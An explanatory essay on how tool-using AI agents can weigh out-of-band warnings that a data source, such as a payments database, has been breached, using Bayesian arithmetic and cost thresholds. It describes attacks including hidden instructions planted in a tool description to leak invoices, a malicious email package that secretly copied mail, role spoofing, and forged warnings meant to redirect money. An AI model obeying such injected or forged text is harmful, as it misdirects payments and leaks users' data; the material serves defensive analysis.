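# How Tool-Using AI Agents Should Handle Security Warnings That Arrive Outside Their Data Channels

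## What an out-of-band security warning is

An out-of-band security warning is a message about the security of a data source that reaches an AI agent by a route the source does not control. An agent here means a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a database query or a web search, and acting on the results. The agent usually has no other information about the world, so if an attacker takes over a tool, it keeps working with whatever data the attacker lets through, which may look normal. An administrator who has found the break-in, or a program that monitors network traffic, may be able to warn the agent. The agent then has to decide how far to trust the data it already holds and what to do about a half-finished task.

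### How text reaches the model

A harness is ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and can block them. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in the company's coding agent, Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either an answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls, and the prompt grows with each one. Once the prompt passes a set length, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version and continues.

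Text enters the prompt through the system prompt, which holds the developers' standing instructions, through the user's messages, and through tool returns, which are the results of tool calls. The harness marks instructions and messages with a role, and marks each tool return as the output of a particular call. In Codex, the roles in descending priority are system, developer, user, and assistant. The model receives all of this text, including the labels, as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text.

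### In-band and out-of-band

The distinction between in-band and out-of-band comes from telephone engineering. In-band signalling sends control commands over the same channel as the conversation, as American long-distance calls once did. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes how callers exploited this and how it was eventually fixed. In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free, and John Draper found that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but callers could still imitate commands as long as both used the same channel. The lasting fix came in the 1980s with Signaling System 7, which used out-of-band signalling, meaning that commands travelled on a separate channel.

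Authentication uses the same idea. A bank that receives a payment order through a web browser sends a confirmation code to the customer's phone. An accounts clerk who is emailed a supplier's new bank details calls the supplier on a number already on file. The second route doesn't have to be especially secure, as long as the same attacker doesn't control it. "Out-of-band" therefore describes a relation between a message and a particular source. An email about a database breach is out-of-band with respect to the database but in-band with respect to the mail server.

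### The payments example

Suppose a payments agent has to pay a supplier's invoice. It looks up the supplier's account number in a database and prepares the transfer. Before the money goes out, the agent receives a notice that someone broke into the database that morning. The account number is in the usual format and nothing in the record looks different, so the agent can't tell from the record whether the supplier provided the number or the intruder put it there.

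According to the notice, the database is a compromised source, meaning that an attacker can alter its contents or code. The notice doesn't indicate whether this account number was changed. The intruder may have changed every record, changed only one, or copied the data without changing anything.

A clerk who accidentally types two digits in the wrong order isn't targeting a particular record, and check digits catch many such errors. But an intruder chooses a record worth changing and enters a real account number, which passes every format test.

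Prompt injection is another, separate problem, in which someone plants text in data so that the model treats it as an instruction. An example is a line in the supplier's record telling the agent to pay all open invoices at once. A swapped account number contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions in data would find nothing in the altered supplier record. The agent does exactly what its user asked, but with a false fact. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction, between an agent that mistakes planted text for its user's instruction and one that never takes data for a command but judges badly because it read something misleading. Its example of the second is a reviewing agent that gives too high a score to a research paper full of praise for itself.

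An attacker can compromise a tool and then use it for prompt injection. Microsoft's incident response team describes a scenario close to the payments case, in which a finance agent has a list of approved vendors, an email connector and an outside service that checks bank details. After the finance team has approved the service, someone edits the description that tells the model how to use it to include hidden instructions. The agent follows them and sends the service a summary of unpaid invoices along with an ordinary query. The service returns "validated", so the analyst sees no sign of a problem. But prompt injection doesn't require a compromised tool, since anyone can send instructions to an email inbox that is working as designed. A compromise doesn't always involve prompt injection either, since a breached database may contain no instructions at all.

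### Warnings, enforced defences and the agent's own doubts

Three quite different things could stop the payment.

- The notice enters the prompt, the model reads it, and the model decides to hold the transfer. This is a warning in the sense used here.
- The harness receives the notice and refuses any payment that uses details from the database, whatever the model writes. This is a defence enforced outside the model.
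- Nobody sends a notice, but the agent sees that a supplier in Leeds suddenly banks in another country, and stops to ask. This is a doubt the agent forms itself.

These cases call on different abilities, but they are easy to confuse because the money isn't transferred in any of them. A model that is good at spotting odd records might still ignore a warning about a record that looks fine, and if a harness blocks the call, we learn nothing about the model's judgement.

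### Who issues warnings

The issuer is the person, organisation or program that sends the warning. Issuers differ in what they are likely to know and in how their words get into the prompt.

- **The operator**, the organisation that runs the agent. Its staff will often be the first to learn of a breach in an internal database, and they can write into the high-priority parts of the prompt.
- **The user**, who may have heard from the supplier by phone. The warning comes in as an ordinary user message.
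- **A software vendor.** Vendors mostly post security notices on their websites, for people to read. An agent that finds such a notice by web search gets it as a tool return, the same class of text as the suspect data.
- **A monitoring system.** Microsoft's Defender for Cloud, for instance, raises alerts on suspicious prompts and tool outputs while an agent runs. If such alerts go only to security staff, the agent learns of them when a person or the harness passes them on.
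- **Another agent**, perhaps one that reconciles bank statements and has seen two suppliers complain of missing money. It may have read corrupted data itself.

The vendor's case shows that a warning can be out-of-band even when it comes through a tool. The vendor's notice is out-of-band if the attacker who controls the database doesn't also control the vendor's website or the search tool that fetched the page. The agent still has to decide whether to believe the notice, since anyone who can get text into the prompt can try to forge one.

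### A separate route that ends in the same text

In the telephone network, the separate channel ran all the way to the equipment that carried out the commands. An agent that reads its warnings has no channel that stays separate to the end. The operator's notice can travel by signed email or through an uncompromised dashboard, but the harness then turns it into text and adds it to the prompt, a few lines below the record it concerns.

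Codex already handles other changes this way. Bolin explains that when a user changes the agent's permissions mid-conversation, the harness appends a new message with the developer role and leaves the earlier messages unchanged, partly because this lets the system reuse computation. A security notice would most naturally arrive the same way. Like those messages, an early warning could be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation.

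Schneier doubts that the telephone remedy is available for language models. He argues, in a passage quoted on the programmer Willison's blog, that nobody can separate a model's data from its commands, because letting data change the model's behaviour is what makes the model useful. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

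A model could in principle use role labels to tell the notice, which is labeled as coming from the developer, from the account number, which is labeled as a tool return, but research suggests that models do so unreliably. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal state which role the model was assigning to a piece of text. In one test conversation, the classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. When the researchers removed every label from the conversation, the average fell only to 83%, because the style of the passages was enough for the model to treat them as reasoning.

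*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that models use both layout and style to identify a message's role, in proportions that vary between models. A model could identify the role reliably by looking back to the last message marker and reading the role beside it, because harnesses separate messages with special markers that cannot occur inside a message. But style, layout and markers nearly always agree in ordinary training conversations, so a model that has learned the wrong cue makes no mistakes for training to correct.

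This matters for warnings in two ways. A model can give text from the wrong channel the authority of the right one, which is the forgery problem. It might also give a genuine warning too little authority, because a terse, machine-written alert under a developer label may look to it like more tool output. Neither group tested security warnings, so the second effect is a guess from their results, though a fairly natural one.

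### Why the warning has to come from outside

Checking every tool once, at installation, and letting the agent watch what the tools return for anything strange both leave gaps, though they would be simpler than delivering warnings.

Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, studied what happens when a tool changes after approval. They installed harmless tools that did small jobs, such as tidying up a document, in seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They then updated each tool so that it kept its name and description and still did its job, but also performed an operation the user had never asked for. The frameworks adopted the new code without examining it again and let it keep the old code's permissions. Overall, the unauthorised operation succeeded 97.6% of the time, while the agents completed 95.9% of the legitimate tasks. Because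 the extra code ran inside the tool, the model made a normal call and got a normal result, with no sign of the extra operation.

The researchers wrote the tools themselves and added the security review at installation, which the frameworks do not include by default. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. The study does show that approval in these systems is tied to a tool's identity and remains in place after the approved code is replaced.

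Kan and colleagues also tested ways to catch the harmful updates. Comparing files showed that the code had changed, but could not separate harmful changes from routine maintenance. Automated review of the new code stopped nearly all the harmful updates when the code was readable, but far fewer once the researchers had obscured it. Running the tools in isolation and recording what they did worked best. This method raised alerts in all 30 tests of harmful versions and in none of the 30 tests of harmless ones, although it can only detect what a tool does during the test. Each method examines code or machine activity, neither of which appears in the agent's prompt, so the agent can't learn the result unless whoever runs the check tells it.

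In a similar documented case from September 2025, a developer published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. It let AI agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery company, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. The package copied Postmark's own library of the same name, without the company's involvement. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. Koi, a security company, discovered the change and published its finding. Koi argued that the AI assistant could not have caught it because all it sees is "a functioning email tool".

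Koi sells detection of such packages, and its claims about scale need some care. It reported 1,500 downloads a week and described tools that behave well for months before turning malicious. The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) reports that the package was uploaded on 15 September, that the malicious version followed on 17 September, and that downloads totalled 1,643, about one week's worth at Koi's rate. If those dates are right, the 15 clean versions that supposedly built up trust came out within about two days. Koi says its figure of 300 affected organisations is a guess.

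The evidence for the hidden copying itself is stronger. Postmark described it in a security alert and told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report, a blog post, to 25 September, eight days after the bad version. A machine-readable OSV entry followed on the 26th, and Postmark also published an alert. All three were intended for people and their software, not for the agents sending the email.

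Other cases have followed. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three consecutive versions of an MCP package for Postman, a tool for software developers, as malicious and links them to a wider campaign against npm packages. Harmful code can also arrive without an update. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package that imitated the name of a database connector and ran its harmful code when installed. A check before installation had a fair chance of catching it.

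In both the update study and the postmark-mcp case, the tools returned correct results and did their damage elsewhere. The payments agent's situation is slightly different because the returned data may itself be false. A well-chosen false account number looks as ordinary as a real one, so the agent still needs someone with another view of the database to tell it about the break-in. Removing a bad source at its origin doesn't warn the agents that use it. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm after Koi got in touch, but, as Koi pointed out, every copy already installed kept forwarding email.

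## How a warning should change belief in the data

The notice of this morning's break-in doesn't mention this supplier's account number, but the payments agent should still trust the number less than it did. Given the relevant rates, the agent can use probability theory to calculate how much less.

### Rebutting and undercutting evidence

*Defeasible Reasoning*, by the philosopher John Pollock, draws a distinction that explains why the notice matters. It deals with sound reasoning whose conclusion can still turn out wrong, such as concluding that a wall is grey because it looks grey. Further information, such as the fact that the lighting is poor, can oblige a person to withdraw the conclusion. Pollock calls such information a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, but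 gives no reason to think the conclusion false.

In his example, someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that not all of them are, which rebuts the conclusion. Simon, whom the person considers very reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark removes the support that Herbert's word had provided, but it isn't evidence that Herbert is wrong about swans, because an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

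Suppose the company has paid the supplier at the same account for years, so the agent has reason to think the supplier still uses it. The database now shows a different account number, which rebuts that belief, but the notice of the break-in undercuts the database. If the supplier phoned to say it had never used the new account, that would be rebutting evidence against the new number.

Pollock adds that a defeated argument can recover. Once Simon has discredited Herbert, it is reasonable again to believe that all swans are white. In the same way, the notice makes the old account the agent's best guess again. If the administrator later withdrew the notice, the new number would regain its support.

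An agent that only looked for contradictions would miss all of this, because the notice is logically consistent with the account number and with everything else the agent believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes a theory of belief revision, by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, in which a thinker who learns something consistent with existing beliefs adds it and keeps all the others. An agent built that way could believe both that an intruder had control of the database and that the number in it was right. The encyclopedia credits Pollock and Hans Rott with the alternative, in which a thinker separates basic beliefs from those inferred from them and redoes the inferences when something new comes in. After reading the notice, an agent built this way would still hold the basic belief that the database returned a certain number at 10:02, but would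 no longer infer that the number belongs to the supplier.

To do this, the agent has to know which of its beliefs came from the database. Philosophers disagree about whether undercutting requires such knowledge. Scott Sturgeon argues that an undercutting defeater works only in combination with the thinker's beliefs about what a belief rests on. Casullo (2018) rejects this in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. *Undercutting Defeat* sides with Pollock on beliefs that people infer from other beliefs, but agrees with Sturgeon that Pollock's account faces problems with the rest. The payments agent inferred the supplier's number from a tool return, so on Pollock's view the notice counts against its belief about the number even if the agent has forgotten where the number came from. But in practice, an agent that has forgotten this can't apply the warning to the right number.

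### How likely a breach is after a warning

Let c be the probability, before any warning, that the database is compromised. The detection rate, s, is the probability that a warning arrives if it is compromised. The false alarm rate, f, is the probability that a warning arrives when the database is sound. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

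probability of compromise after a warning = sc / (sc + f(1 − c))

The numerator covers the cases with both a breach and a warning. The denominator adds the false alarms.

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of databases are compromised (c = 0.001), 90% of compromised databases produce a warning (s = 0.9), and 1% of sound ones do too (f = 0.01). Out of a million databases, 1,000 are compromised, and 900 of those produce a warning. The other 999,000 are sound, but they produce 9,990 false alarms. Of the 10,890 warnings, 900 are true, or 8.3%.

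This figure seems low for a system that catches nine breaches in ten and raises a false alarm for only one sound database in a hundred. People who expect a much higher figure are overlooking how rare breaches are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the true cases.

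Axelsson then applied the argument to software that searches computer logs for intruders. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 comes from an intrusion. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Lowering the detection rate made much less difference. With false alarms at 1 in 100,000, a drop in detection from 100% to 70% reduced the share of real alarms from two-thirds to 58%.

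Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of detectors. Some came close, but several had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Those tests are more than 25 years old, and he called his assumed probabilities subjective. His rates also apply to "events" of ten log records each, so they can't simply be applied to notices from an administrator, though the same arithmetic can. In the payments example, perfect detection would raise the probability of a breach after one warning from 8.3% to only 9.1%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 would raise it to 90%. An administrator who confirms a break-in before writing to the agent probably has a far lower false alarm rate than a monitor that reacts to any unusual traffic, so one message from the administrator may be as strong evidence as several from the monitor.

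An agent should not ignore a warning just because it is 92% likely to be false, since the warning has still raised the probability of a breach more than eightyfold, from 0.1% to 8.3%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes organisations that forget the base rate and act on every signal, at high cost, and others that ignore signals and so make their detectors useless.

The combined effect of several warnings is easier to calculate with odds. Before any warning, the odds of a breach are 1 to 999. A warning is 90 times as likely from a compromised database as from a sound one (0.9 divided by 0.01), so it multiplies the odds by 90, giving 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. A second, independent warning multiplies them by 90 again, giving 8,100 to 999, or about 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%.

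### From the database to the account number

The agent has to pay into a particular account, so it needs to know how much these figures should change its confidence in the account number on its screen. Bovens and Hartmann model this kind of problem in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002). In their model, a scientific instrument is either fully reliable and always reports the truth, or a randomizer that gives a positive report with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. The scientist doesn't know which kind it is, and each report changes both the probability of the hypothesis and the probability that the instrument is reliable.

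Their model also expresses undercutting in terms of probability. Learning that the instrument is unreliable doesn't change the probability of the hypothesis until there is a report to discount. Someone who hasn't looked at the supplier's record should therefore assign the same probability to the supplier having changed banks whether or not there was a break-in.

Suppose that 2% of suppliers have changed accounts since their last payment. A sound database shows every real change and, because of clerical errors, shows a false one with probability 0.001. A compromised database shows a new account with probability 0.5, whether or not the supplier has changed accounts. This is close to Bovens and Hartmann's model, with a small error rate added for the sound database.

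The agent sees a new account number. If the supplier really moved, the probability of seeing one is (1 − c) + 0.5c, which simplifies to 1 − 0.5c. If the supplier didn't move, the probability is 0.001(1 − c) + 0.5c. Weighting these by 0.02 and 0.98 gives:

probability that the change is genuine = 0.02(1 − 0.5c) / [0.02(1 − 0.5c) + 0.98(0.001(1 − c) + 0.5c)]

- With no warning, c is 0.001, and the result is 0.01999 / (0.01999 + 0.00147), or 93%.
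- After one warning, c is 0.083, and the result is 0.0192 / (0.0192 + 0.0414), or 32%.
- After two independent warnings, c is 0.89, and the result is 0.0111 / (0.0111 + 0.4363), or about 2.5%.

The same method gives the probability that a record is right when it still shows the old account.

| | No warning | One warning | Two independent warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database is compromised | 0.1% | 8.3% | 89% |
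| A new account is genuine | 93% | 32% | 2.5% |
| An unchanged account is still right | 99.999% | 99.9% | 98.4% |

After one warning, the database is still probably sound, with an 8.3% chance of compromise. But a new account number in it is probably not genuine, because new accounts appear for only about 2% of suppliers if the database is sound and for half if it is compromised. Seeing one after the warning therefore raises the probability of compromise to 68%. Without a warning, the same record would raise it only from 0.1% to 2.3%.

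However many warnings arrive, the probability that the change is genuine never falls below 2%, the rate at which suppliers move anyway. Purely undercutting evidence should have this effect, because a worthless record leaves the agent where it would have been without the record. A real intruder might be worse than a randomizer, though. If every new number in a compromised database were the intruder's own, the probability that the displayed account belonged to the supplier would be 30% after one warning and 0.5% after two. The second figure is below the 2% base rate because a new number in a compromised database would always be false, so the warnings would be partly rebutting evidence.

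The warnings should hardly lower the agent's confidence in a record that still shows the account the company paid last month. Even after two warnings, the record is 98.4% likely to be right, mostly because 98% of suppliers haven't changed accounts. But the agent has to know last month's account number from somewhere the intruder couldn't write to, such as the bank's own list of past payments, because an intruder could change a payment history in the same database to match the false number.

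These results depend heavily on the guess that a compromised database shows new accounts half the time. If it showed them for only 1% of suppliers, one warning would reduce the probability that a new account is genuine from 95% to 91%. But an intruder who alters few records will probably choose the ones attached to large invoices, so the average rate of tampering would understate the risk for a large invoice.

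Reading more records can also lower confidence in the data. Bovens and Hartmann found that a second positive result from the same instrument, on a different prediction of the same hypothesis, can lower confidence in the hypothesis. This happens mainly when the scientist already distrusts the instrument and a randomizer would often give positive results, because a run of positive results then suggests that the instrument is a randomizer. Similarly, suppose that after one warning the payments agent opens another supplier's record and finds a new account there too. If suppliers change banks independently of each other, the probability that the first supplier's change is genuine falls from 32% to about 4%.

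### When agreement is worth nothing

An agent that doubts the number might check it in the accounting system and the purchasing portal. If both copy their supplier details from the breached database, they will show the same number whether or not it is correct. Their agreement is equally likely either way, so it multiplies the odds by one, and the probability stays at 32% however many such tools agree.

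Running the same query again doesn't help either, because once the intruder has written a false number to a database row, every query returns it. Bovens and Hartmann found that repeated positive reports from one instrument support a hypothesis, sometimes more than reports from two independent instruments do, but that result doesn't apply here. In their model, an unreliable instrument produces each answer independently, so a run of matching answers is some evidence that the instrument is reliable.

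A call to the supplier is an independent check, provided the agent gets the phone number from somewhere other than the database. Suppose the person who answers confirms a real change 95% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 1% of the time. A confirmation multiplies the odds that the change is real by 95, which raises the probability from 32% to 98%. After two warnings, the same confirmation would raise the probability from 2.5% to only 71%, so even a good independent check might not be enough.

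Warnings can repeat each other too. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2017), a report by Kantor, Egan and colleagues for the US Department of Homeland Security, quotes a government specialist who has "a high degree of certainty" that someone has checked a threat when a Homeland Security bulletin and an FBI bulletin both identify it. That is reasonable if the agencies found the threat separately, but an FBI bulletin that merely repeats the Homeland Security one adds very little.

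In the payments example, a monitor might raise an alert that the administrator then forwards to the agent. The agent has two messages but only one piece of evidence, so the probability of a breach is 8.3%, not 89%. It would be higher if the administrator had examined the database before forwarding the alert. Kantor and colleagues call the danger of counting the same evidence twice an echo chamber. They recommend labeling every report as either a new event or a further report about a known one, rather than using more complicated mathematics. An agent could use the label to decide whether to multiply the odds again.

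Warnings that come with the issuer's own estimate, such as "80% sure", need different treatment. In one example, Kantor and colleagues combine two reports of 80% by converting each to odds of 4 to 1 and multiplying them to get 16 to 1, or 94%. For a yes-or-no question like whether there was a breach, this is correct only if the odds were even before either report. An issuer who is 80% sure of a breach with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 must have evidence about 4,000 times as likely with a breach as without one. If two issuers reached that estimate independently, and both allowed for the base rate correctly, a breach would be practically certain. The agent shouldn't apply the base rate again to an estimate that already includes it.

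The same reasoning answers a question that Kantor and colleagues leave open, which is whether two reports of medium confidence should raise or lower the recipient's confidence. They describe two analysts who expected a serious threat and found that it didn't look too bad, and two others who expected nothing and began to worry. Both pairs could end with the same estimate. The evidence is how far each analyst moved from their starting point, and a report of "medium" doesn't include that.

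### The time and scope of a breach

A notice usually arrives after the damage has begun. In the postmark-mcp case, the public report came eight days after the malicious version. The payments agent therefore has to reconsider data it read before the notice, as well as anything it reads afterwards. But it needn't discount all the data equally. If the intruder got in on Tuesday morning, a copy of the supplier list made on Sunday is free of the intruder's changes, provided the intruder couldn't reach the copy.

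Using Sunday's copy means assuming that the supplier hasn't changed banks since. Pollock calls this temporal projection, the principle that it is reasonable to believe something that was true earlier is still true until there is evidence to the contrary. His example is a person in a courtyard who reads one clock tower, turns around to read another, and assumes that the first clock hasn't jumped in the meantime. Account numbers are stable enough for this to work over a few days, but bank balances change too often.

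To account for timing, let w be the probability that, if there was a breach, the intruder could have altered this record before the agent read it. The formula for the account number then uses cw in place of c. After one warning, c is 8.3%, and a new account is 80% likely to be genuine if w is 0.1, compared with 32% if w is 1. If the agent certainly read the record before the breach, the warning is no reason to discount the number.

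It is often harder to establish when a breach began than when it was discovered. "This morning" may only be when the administrator noticed it. The database records when each entry last changed, but an intruder with enough access could alter those records too. A timestamp in the harness's log of tool calls is better evidence of when the agent read the number, though it doesn't show when the intruder got in.

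The scope of the break-in also affects w. For account numbers, w stays near zero if the break-in was confined to the table of delivery addresses, or if the intruder could read the data but not write it, although in the second case the intruder may now have the supplier's details. The postmark-mcp package harmed its users by copying their emails. A warning about it would have been a good reason to stop sending mail through it, but a much weaker reason to doubt its confirmation that a message had gone out. The agent therefore needs to know what the intruder could do. If the notice leaves this out, the agent has to estimate w, and a short notice such as "database breached, investigating" is consistent with almost any value.

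### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats the rates as known, but they rarely are. Kantor and colleagues found no established practice for expressing confidence in security reports, and a system administrator who checked entries in one automated feed found no field for confidence. Their evidence comes mainly from eight formal interviews and a small expert panel in 2017, and they call their results preliminary. An issuer who wanted to state a false alarm rate would also need a long record of past warnings and their outcomes.

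Errors in the prior probability change the result greatly. The probability that a new account is genuine after one warning would be 79% if c were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and 6% if c were 1 in 100. The direction of the change is therefore much more certain than its size, and an agent that reported "32%" to its user would overstate its precision.

The calculation also assumes that warnings are independent, which they may not be even when they come from separate issuers. A routine software update that produces unusual traffic could set off two monitors from different companies, even if neither copies the other. The second alarm would add little evidence, because whatever caused the first false alarm would probably have caused the second.

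Finally, the false alarm rate covers only honest mistakes. Someone might deliberately send a false warning to delay a payment or steer the agent towards a different source. Past errors don't show how often that happens, so the agent has to establish who sent the warning before it can assign a value to f.

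## Choosing what to do after a warning

One warning lowers the probability that the new account number on the payments agent's screen is genuine from 93% to 32%. Whether the agent should still pay depends on how much a wrong payment would cost and what else the agent could do.

### Six possible responses

The agent first needs to know which of its remaining steps depend on the database. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) similarly advises the company's models to work out which actions are sensitive to their assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate, so that they don't misread the user or get misled by a third party. An agent that relies on a record after a break-in is also assuming that the record is sound. The transfer depends on that assumption, but adding up the invoice doesn't.

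For the steps that do depend on it, the agent has six options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

- Continue as planned. This avoids the cost of overreacting, and is right when the breach can't have affected the data in question.
- Continue and disclose the doubt. The agent pays and tells the user that the account number came from a suspect database. This doesn't prevent a wrong payment, but someone may be able to recall it, and nobody will later mistake the number for a verified one.
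- Check by an independent route, such as a call to the supplier. This protects against the false number itself.
- Pause. This prevents an irreversible loss for as long as the pause lasts, but produces no new information.
- Quarantine the source, which means using neither the database nor anything derived from it until someone clears it. This protects later payments too, but stops every task that needs the database.
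- Hand over to a person. This guards against the agent's own poor judgement and covers decisions it has no authority to make. A person who only looks at the same record knows no more than the agent does.

This order is rough, since a one-minute pause is less disruptive than a phone call. The agent can combine options, for example by holding one payment while it calls the supplier and continuing with the rest.

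An agent that stops a payment after a warning still needs to investigate, because the supplier still needs to be paid. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the term "investigated non-action" for gathering the evidence that shows why an action shouldn't be taken, and then not taking it. They tested ten combinations of model and harness on fictional tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare. When the right outcome was to do nothing, the agents stopped before finishing the required investigation in 22% to 63% of runs. The tasks involved incomplete evidence, not breach notices, but an agent that pauses a payment and never calls the supplier would be making the same mistake.

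### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the invoice is for €2,000, and money sent to a false account can't be recovered. A phone call to the supplier costs €200 in staff time and delay, and shows whether the account number is correct. If p is the probability that the account number is false and L is the amount at stake, paying without calling has an expected loss of pL, the average loss over many such payments.

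Before the warning, p is 6.8% and the expected loss is about €137, so the call costs more than it saves. After the warning, p is 68% and the expected loss is about €1,370, so the call saves about €1,170 on average.

The break-even probability is the value of p at which paying and calling cost the same. If C is the cost of the call, then:

pL = C, so p = C / L = 200 / 2,000 = 10%

In the payments example, p reaches 10% when the probability of a breach is about 1 in 400. That probability started at 1 in 1,000, so even a weak warning, only two and a half times as likely to come from a compromised database as from a sound one, would justify the call.

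The agent can therefore make a good decision without knowing the probabilities precisely. If the prior probability of a breach were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss after the warning would be about €420, and if it were 1 in 100, about €1,880. The agent should call in both cases. The decision depends more on the guess about how intruders behave. If a compromised database showed new accounts for only 1% of suppliers, the expected loss would be slightly under €200 and the call would no longer be worthwhile.

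People who answer the phone sometimes make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of false numbers, the agent will still make a wrong payment about 0.7% of the time, which adds only €14 to the expected cost of calling.

With the same €200 call, the decision changes with the size of the invoice:

| Invoice | Break-even probability | Expected loss, no warning | Expected loss, one warning | When to call |
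|---|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | 100% | €14 | €137 | Never |
| €500 | 40% | €34 | €342 | After a warning |
| €2,000 | 10% | €137 | €1,370 | After a warning |
| €20,000 | 1% | €1,370 | €13,700 | Always |

For an invoice with a new account number, the call is worthwhile above about €2,900 if there has been no warning, and above about €290 after one warning. If the account is on the bank's own list of past payments, the expected loss on a €2,000 invoice after one warning is about €2, so the agent can keep paying most suppliers as usual.

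Whether a loss can be reversed matters as much as its size. If the bank can recover a fraction r of a misdirected payment, the expected loss falls to p(1 − r)L. After the warning, the call is still worthwhile unless the bank can recover more than about 85% of the payment. An agent could reasonably email a draft report with a note that its figures are suspect, but call before making an irreversible transfer.

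The agent could also pay the supplier's old account. This is correct if the supplier hasn't changed accounts. If the supplier has changed accounts, it may still own the old one, and if the old one is closed, the bank will probably return the money. The mistake might delay payment by a few days, whereas paying the intruder would cost €2,000. When the agent has the old number from a safe record, this may take less effort than the call. But the user didn't ask for it, so the agent needs permission and should say what it has done.

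### What makes a check independent

A check is worth running only if some possible result would change what the agent does. Checking a record against the same suspect database fails this test, because an intruder who can write a false account number can also mark it "verified". An agent that treats that result as confirmation is worse off than if it hadn't checked.

An unfavourable answer can be evidence even when it comes from the suspect source. If the database's own log shows that someone changed the account number at three in the morning, that counts against the number, because an intruder would have had no reason to add that entry.

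The phone number and email address in the supplier's record are no safer than the account number, and a colleague who is asked to check may look the supplier up in the same database. It is better to call the supplier on a phone number from a signed contract and ask them to read out their account number. A busy person who is asked "is this number right?" may say yes without checking.

The check must also provide evidence about the exact item the agent is about to act on, as Lin and colleagues require. If the agent is refunding one charge, looking up another charge for the same amount doesn't count. Similarly, confirming one supplier's new account doesn't confirm the next supplier's.

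Even a small chance that the intruder controls the second route makes a confirmation much weaker evidence. Suppose that if the new account number is false, there is a 10% chance that the intruder has arranged to answer the phone. The call would then confirm a false number about 11% of the time instead of 1%, and a confirmation would raise the probability that the account is genuine to only 80% instead of 98%. The remaining expected loss would be about €400, enough to justify a second €200 check by another route.

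A claim that someone has already checked is also no substitute for checking. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues withheld a record needed to justify an action, and the three agents they tested still acted in 23, 20 and 23 of 43 tasks. When the requester claimed that someone had checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted less often, in 6, 10 and 6 tasks. Acting less often was safer, but the experiment doesn't establish why the claim made the agents more cautious.

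### Why a pause may need less proof

Some warnings ask the agent only to stop. Others ask for a new action, such as moving the company's money to a "safe" account or installing a fix. The argument for requiring less proof in the first case has four premises:

1. Someone who forges a warning gains only from what the recipient does in response.
2. If the agent pauses, the forger gains a delay, and the agent can usually resume at little cost.
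3. If the agent moves money or installs code, the forger may gain the money or control of a machine, and the agent may be unable to undo it.
4. The more the agent would lose by acting on a false warning, compared with what it would gain by acting on a true one, the surer it should be that the warning is true.

It follows that a request to pause usually needs less proof than a request to do something new.

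Stated exactly, the fourth premise is that the agent should comply when the probability that the warning is true exceeds H / (H + B), where B is the average benefit of complying if the warning is true and H is the harm of complying if it is false. If a pause would save €1,000 on average when the warning is true and cost €20 when it is false, the agent should pause if the warning is more than 2% likely to be true. If moving €100,000 to a new account would also save €1,000 on average when the warning is true, but would lose the whole sum when the warning is a forgery, the agent should move the money only if it is more than 99% sure that the warning is true.

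Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Claude should be more cautious about instructions that unlock behaviour than about instructions to be more conservative. In one example, the user's turn includes an instruction not to swear, supposedly from the operator. Claude can comply because it would do so even if the user had written the instruction. This adds a reason missing from the four premises, which is that the agent doesn't need to establish who made a request if anyone in the conversation could legitimately make it. For example, a payments agent's user can presumably ask it to hold a payment, but probably can't authorise it to empty the company's account.

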